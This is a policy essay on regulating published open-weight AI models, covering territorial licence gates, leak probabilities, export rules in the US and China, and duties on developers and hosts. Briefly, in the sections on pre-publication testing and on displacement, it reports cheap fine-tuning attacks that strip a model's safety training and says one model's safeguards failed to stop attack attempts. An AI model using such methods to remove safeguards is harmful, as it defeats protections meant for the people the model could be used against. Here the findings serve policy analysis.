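Suppose a developer in Toronto publishes the weights of a model that can interpret photographs. The licence grants no rights to anyone based in the EU and forbids everyone else from offering the model, or a product containing it, on the EU market. The developer gates the download on Hugging Face, turns on the EU setting and approves all other users automatically.

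A programmer in São Paulo downloads the weights, compresses them and posts the result without access restrictions. A company in Copenhagen finds this copy and builds it into a program that Danish insurers use to assess damaged cars.

If the developer only had to make reasonable efforts to keep EU users away from its own download page, it has probably complied, because it used the available block and nobody in Denmark got past it. If it promised that the model would not reach the EU, it has failed. The developer can't tell this from its access records, which show one download by a user in Brazil who was entitled to it.

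The developer should act when someone tells it about the copy. Its licence forbids offering the model on the EU market, which a page open to anyone in Denmark probably does, so the developer can ask the programmer to add a gate or ask the host to remove the page. If the licence had only required redistributors to include a copy of it with the weights, the developer would have had no good ground for complaint. A developer that wants its exclusion to apply to copies should therefore require anyone who reposts the weights to use the same gate and territorial block.

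The programmer's position under the AI Act is less certain. Someone who posts a compressed model for free as a hobby is probably not supplying it commercially. A consulting firm that posted the same file to attract clients would have a weaker case for arguing that the Act does not apply to it.

The Copenhagen company has the most serious problem. It has no licence, and by selling the program to insurers it has brought the model onto the EU market. Under the Commission's guidelines, it would have to meet the duties of the model's provider, which include documenting a training run it did not observe and summarising data it cannot identify. The developer could supply this information, but has little reason to help a company that used its model without permission. The company's realistic options are to switch to another model or ask the developer for a licence. If the developer granted one, it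 could no longer say it had clearly excluded the EU.

The outcome changes if the developer uses terms like Meta's. A Toronto software company could then lawfully sell the same kind of program to the Danish insurers, who could lawfully use it. The Copenhagen company would still have no licence. But the developer would have accepted that its model would be sold in the EU inside other companies' products, so the provider's duties would probably remain with the developer. To pass them on, it would have to give up all its customers' European sales.

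## Why the standard fails for published weights

The developer in Toronto used every control its host offered, and Danish insurers still used its model. A stricter gate would probably only have delayed this, because it screens the people who download from the developer, but any of them can pass the files to someone else.

### How one copy defeats every gate

Copying a model costs almost nothing compared with training it. Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model that British and American testers assessed in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At half a byte each, they would take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than most models, and a one-gigabit connection could transfer them in a little over three hours.

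Once someone posts a copy of the weights on a public page without a gate, people in the excluded country can get it without a VPN or a false declaration. The copy runs without contacting the developer, so the developer gets none of the evidence of evasion that builds up at an API provider. If someone reports a copy, the developer has no account to close and can't delete the files from a stranger's computer.

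Suppose a developer approves n downloaders, and each has the same probability p of making the weights public. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them does so is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one public copy is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 1,000 downloaders and p at 0.5%, the chance is about 99%. On average five of them would republish, and one is enough.

| Approved downloaders | p = 0.5% | p = 0.05% | p = 0.005% |
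|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 39% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 39% | 5% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99% | 39% |

These values of p are invented, since nobody seems to have measured how often approved downloaders republish, but they still show how little ordinary vetting achieves. If better vetting halves p to 0.25%, the chance of a public copy among 1,000 downloaders falls only from 99% to 92%, so the expense of vetting may well exceed the harm it prevents. To get that chance below 5%, each of the 1,000 downloaders would need to have less than about a 1-in-19,500 chance of republishing. Approving only ten people would be an easier way to get below 5%, but that would hardly count as publishing the model.

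This result depends heavily on the assumption that downloaders decide independently. Suppose there is an even chance that a model is so dull that nobody republishes it, and an even chance that it is exciting and each downloader republishes it with probability 1%. The average probability is still 0.5%, but the chance of a public copy among 1,000 downloaders drops to about 50%, because the downloaders now tend to act alike. If everyone still decides independently but a few careless people account for most of the risk, the chance is slightly higher than the formula gives.

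If 0.5% of 1,000 excluded users get into an API, the provider can revoke access for those five, so a drafter could reasonably accept that rate. The same rate among approved downloaders of weights probably means that anyone in the excluded country can get the model, because downloaded weights can be copied and shared.

A reasonable-efforts duty can fail in two ways. If it requires only what a developer can feasibly do, a download gate and an IP address block satisfy it, even though the model still reaches the excluded country. A duty strict enough to keep the model out can be met only by not publishing the weights, and the drafter should say so openly.

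### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, the first model in its Llama series, and offered the weights to researchers whose applications it approved case by case. About a week later, someone posted a link to a copy on the message board 4chan. People were soon passing the files directly from computer to computer, so no single website could remove them, though Meta did send removal requests to sites that hosted copies or tools for downloading them. By mid-March, hobbyists were running the smallest version on their laptops.

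The formula predicts a leak like this one, but a single leak is not enough to determine p. The person responsible may not even have been an approved applicant.

The lack of a licence probably still kept many established companies away from the leaked files, but anyone less worried about one had to wait only about a week. A court that looked only at Meta's conduct might well have called it reasonable, since Meta reviewed applications individually, which is more than many publishers of weights do today.

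### The gun files

Blocking foreign access to a file after it is published does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. In May 2013, for example, Defense Distributed, a Texas group, posted plans for a plastic pistol that people could make with a 3D printer. Within days, the State Department told the group to take them down, saying that posting them might amount to exporting arms data without a licence. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies stayed on file-sharing sites.

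In 2018 the government settled a lawsuit with Defense Distributed and agreed to let the group publish its files. Several states objected. The group agreed to block visitors from Pennsylvania, but someone in Pittsburgh could still get a copy made in 2013 from another source. A federal judge in Seattle, Robert Lasnik, then suspended the permission to publish online. The group responded by selling the files directly to customers in the United States.

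Lasnik did not accept that the existing copies made a new posting harmless. He thought a determined person might find a file in an obscure part of the internet, but that it would be much easier to find on a well-known website. This is the best argument for continuing to control the original source after a leak. It is less convincing for AI models, because people post modified copies on the same popular hosting sites as the originals.

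### Published material under US export rules

US export rules mostly do not apply to published material. BIS's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes technology or software from the regulations once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". SLAC's *Publicly Available*, guidance from an American national laboratory, lists posting on public websites as a way to publish.

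One exception to the rule keeps some published encryption software under control. Another, dating from January 2020, covers files posted online that a machine can use to make a firearm or its frame (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). BIS could write a similar exception for weights, which would give it a legal basis for punishing a publisher but would not get the copies back.

The January 2025 control on model weights applied only to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), exporters needed a licence for every destination, with an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries that stored the weights securely. BIS would normally have refused licences for everyone else.

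Open-weight models were exempt whatever their size. A developer would have needed a licence to give its weights to one bank in Brazil, but not to publish them for the whole world. This makes some sense as a rule about what a government can enforce, since a developer can choose and check a single recipient, but it looks absurd as a way of keeping models from anyone.

The control would also have shrunk as open models improved. It exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than was needed to match the best open one, so a strong release from a Chinese developer could have freed some American closed models from the licence requirement. A company that privately trained an open model much further could come under the control again. Perkins Coie says this happened once the extra training exceeded 25% of the total, while Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025)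 gives 10%. Both also give an alternative threshold as an absolute number of operations.

When BIS issued the rule, it believed that no existing model met the criteria, and it rescinded the control in November 2026 without ever enforcing it. The control therefore provides no evidence about whether restricting closed weights works.

Mondaq adds that the exemption for open-weight models depended on their licence terms. A licence that excludes European companies, or an access gate that blocks some applicants, might count as a restriction on dissemination. If so, a developer that took precautions would have had to follow the export rules, while a competitor that posted its weights with no conditions would not. Any future export control should specify how it treats gated models, because otherwise developers have a reason to remove their gates.

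The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS has long treated software as exported when it is offered for download abroad, but not when people abroad use it on an American server. The June 2026 order to Anthropic departed from that view of remote use. A similar order could in principle cover weights that a developer is about to publish, because they don't yet qualify as published. Nobody seems to have tested this in court.

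### China's Announcement 48

China's proposed rules also distinguish between handing over a model and letting people use it. On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries issued Announcement No. 48, which would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that exporters would need a licence for the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any one of three tests:

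- The developer trained it with at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities.

Foreign customers could still use these models through an API, an app or online software, but installing one on infrastructure abroad would require a licence. In answers that the technology site IT之家 reprinted in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry says the deciding question is whether restricted technology leaves China. The ministry also excludes lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. This is a little odd, since such a version puts its weights on the device, but a model that fits on a phone is unlikely to meet any of the three tests.

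The assurance about APIs covers only models in the restricted category. Akin notes that the draft would prohibit the export of models that are trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive category of information, and then provided as services.

The draft would not apply to weights that are already public. For new open releases, the ministry promises automatic licences, so that exports can go ahead on registration, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The draft therefore comes close to requiring a licence to publish, even if that licence is meant to be more or less automatic. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, thinks it is unclear what this will mean in practice (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

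ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, points out that developers have an incentive to publish large models before the rule becomes final, because those models will be exempt. It counted four Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters. None had reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October, and the largest training runs were at about a fifth of that. ChinaTalk also warns that developers could keep the number of parameters just under the limit. They would have to accept smaller models, and at least one developer, Alibaba, plans larger ones, with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

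The consultation closed on 15 November, and on 3 December HSF Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. Since 16 October, a temporary rule has required exporters to register exports of the listed technologies. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases, according to ChinaTalk.

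### Keeping a model out of one US state

Opponents of state AI laws often argue that a small developer cannot keep a model out of a single state. Suppose two programmers in Austin publish a model for free, and New York makes publishers liable for any harmful use of their models there. The programmers can't reliably block New Yorkers. Databases that locate users by IP address nearly always get the country right, but on mobile networks they are typically off by around 200 km. A user in New Jersey could also send the files to someone in New York. The programmers must therefore follow New York's law everywhere or stop publishing, which means one state has in effect legislated for the whole country.

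This is a fair objection to a law that makes liability depend on where a model ends up. New Jersey passed a similar law for guns in 2018, making it a crime to distribute digital gun files to people in the state who are not licensed manufacturers.

The objection is much weaker against the main state laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The programmers in Austin would have no duties under it. A large developer can publish its safety framework once and comply without knowing where its users live.

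The Supreme Court has also given states considerable freedom to regulate products from other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, although nearly all of the pork came from outside the state. The case is only partly comparable, because a farmer can raise separate pigs for California, but a publisher cannot keep a separate version of the weights within one state. A state that wants to regulate small publishers should therefore limit their duties to their own conduct, such as testing the model, running the download page and answering notices about dangerous copies.

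### Duties before publication

Since the developer loses control at publication, the useful duties have to come earlier.

Anyone who downloads a model can modify it, so testing only the version the developer plans to publish is not enough. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment that undid a model's safety training with ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. It also cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that a few dozen examples and a few minutes can be enough to remove a model's safeguards. Testers should therefore measure what a model can do after someone has removed its refusals.

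Testing protects people only if the results can stop the release. The developer should have to state in advance which results would do so, and an outside body should run at least the most important tests. Otherwise a developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model will be tempted to find its results acceptable.

In a staged release, a developer offers a model through an API first and publishes the weights later. In the meantime it can see how people misuse the model, fix what it can and still decide against publication. Moonshot used a short staged release for Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski record that it launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American assessment came out on 23 July, which left four days to act on it.

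Four days is enough time to cancel a release, but not to retrain a model or for hospitals to repair the flaws the model can find. A duty of staged release should set a minimum period, perhaps a few months for models that do well on dangerous tasks. The delay would hurt clinics that cannot send patient records to an outside company and many researchers who study how models work, because they need the weights.

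Before Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, it carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

Instead of training a model to refuse dangerous requests, a developer can try to keep it from acquiring the capability at all, for instance by leaving material on cyberattacks out of its training data. This matters for open weights because removing a refusal is much easier than teaching a model a skill it lacks. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

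Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing harmful skills from a model offers a good balance of cost and effectiveness but cannot eliminate the risk. A well-funded group could train the missing skill back in. It is also hard to remove only the harmful part of a skill that defenders need too. Ding and Anderson describe recent Chinese models as weaker at attack and better at defence, but they give no test scores, so it is unclear how cleanly developers can separate the two.

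A developer can also withhold the weights. Alibaba did so with the latest version of its flagship Qwen model, although the Qwen series has been among the most downloaded open-weight families. A developer that withholds its weights still has to control access to its API, which a reasonable-efforts duty can address.

**A licence to publish** would require developers to get a government agency's approval before releasing weights above some threshold. It is the only one of these duties that takes the final decision away from the developer, so it is the only one that would stop a reckless developer. It also carries the greatest risk of abuse, because an agency could delay a release to protect a domestic company or to suppress a model whose answers it disliked.

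The threshold is hard to choose. Training operations and parameters are easy to count but only roughly related to danger, and a top-ten ranking depends on who draws it up. A threshold based on test results would be better. For example, a developer might need approval only if its model could complete a simulated attack on a company network more often than any model already public. The counts could still be used first to decide which developers must run the test, which would exempt nearly all small developers.

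### Duties on hosts

Companies that store weights or run them for others still have some control after publication. A site such as Hugging Face can check whether a new upload is identical to a file that a developer has asked it to gate. This works only for exact copies, since compressing or retraining a model changes the file. Hugging Face also can't review every upload by hand, because it hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes. It is therefore realistic to require a site to respond promptly to specific notices, but not to keep out every copy of a restricted model.

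Cloud companies that run open models for paying customers have the same kinds of customer records as a closed model's provider, so the law can require the same reasonable efforts from them. This would matter most for very large models, which few people can run on their own equipment. A sanctioned company could download the weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters for free, but it would still have to find a data centre to run the model, and a compliant one would refuse.

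The duty would do little about small models, which people can run privately on a laptop. Its effect would also depend on other countries imposing similar duties, because a customer refused by a Dutch data centre can try one abroad.

Gomes would go further and build controls into the hardware that could verify what chips were running and limit large unapproved workloads. These controls could apply to people who run models themselves. But they would require chips with the right features, would not cover the many chips already in use, and raise worries about surveillance. A legislature could fund the research now, but it can't rely on the result yet.

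### Displacement to less governed models

Gomes objects to restricting open weights mainly because he thinks people denied a model will find another way to use AI, probably under less supervision. He expects them to turn to informal channels, foreign cloud services and providers outside Western regulation. As evidence, he cites chip smuggling, including a network that moved at least $160 million in restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that their employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

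The burden would fall unequally across countries. Gomes notes that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, the data-centre areas where outside customers can rent computing, and only 30 of those countries offer the chips that AI models normally need. A ministry in one of the other countries may have no practical way to run AI under its own control except to download a small open model.

This evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that evasion cancels out the benefits. Smugglers obtained some chips, but at considerable cost and risk. An employee's use of a forbidden chatbot to draft an email is weak evidence of what a criminal would do without a model that can break into a hospital's computers. Users who lose access to one model may also end up with a weaker one.

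Gomes himself offers the best answer. He expects less displacement where people have a supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud service. A government that restricts the weights of one powerful model could pay for hosted access to it in poorer countries and leave smaller models free to download. The ministry would still depend on a foreign provider for the strongest model, and such access can disappear quickly, as the June 2026 order showed, so it would need a contract that guarantees notice and a period of continued service.

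Gomes also argues that restricting open weights misses the real weakness, because the cheap attack on safety training also worked on a closed model, through the provider's own customisation service. Gomes is right about the attack, but the provider of a closed model can inspect the training examples, test the customised model and shut it down, while the publisher of an open model can't.

### Free expression

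A licensing requirement makes people get official permission before they publish, and American courts distrust this more than any other kind of restriction on speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections regardless.

These protections seem sensible because they would improve the regime even if a court later decided that weights were not speech. They could follow *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court allowed film licensing only if the censor had to prove that a film was unprotected, decide quickly and go to court to keep a ban in place. For weights, this would mean a deadline of perhaps 30 days, written criteria based on a model's capabilities rather than the content of its output, and approval by default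 if the agency does not act.

The 30-day deadline is also a problem because a difficult safety test may take longer, and a mistaken approval cannot be undone. The agency could ask a judge for more time in a particular case. Requiring developers to test their models and publish the results would avoid most of the difficulty, because no official could forbid a release, but it would also let a developer publish a dangerous model with an honest warning attached.

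### Foreign substitutes

If American developers withhold their weights, users can download a Chinese model instead. The same argument weakened US encryption controls in the 1990s, and it is stronger now than it was a year ago. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, up from 24% for the previous best open-weight model. Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting attacks.

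In the July assessment, however, the substitute was still clearly worse. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached 28.5. Withholding the stronger weights therefore gives defenders a few more months to repair their systems.

Chinese developers may not publish everything either. Alibaba withheld its flagship weights, and Beijing's draft would let it require licences for the strongest models, though it now promises to grant them automatically. Ding and Anderson cite a report by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, which gives other governments a reason to raise the matter with Beijing. An agreement between the two countries on testing before publication would answer the objection better than either government could alone, but neither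 has much reason to trust the other's tests.

A restriction on publishing weights should end once models of similar ability are freely available, because after that it mainly hurts the developers who obey it. The comparison must be with weights that people can already download. If developers could cite a rival's planned release, two of them could release a dangerous new capability in the same month, and each could claim that its own release had made no difference.
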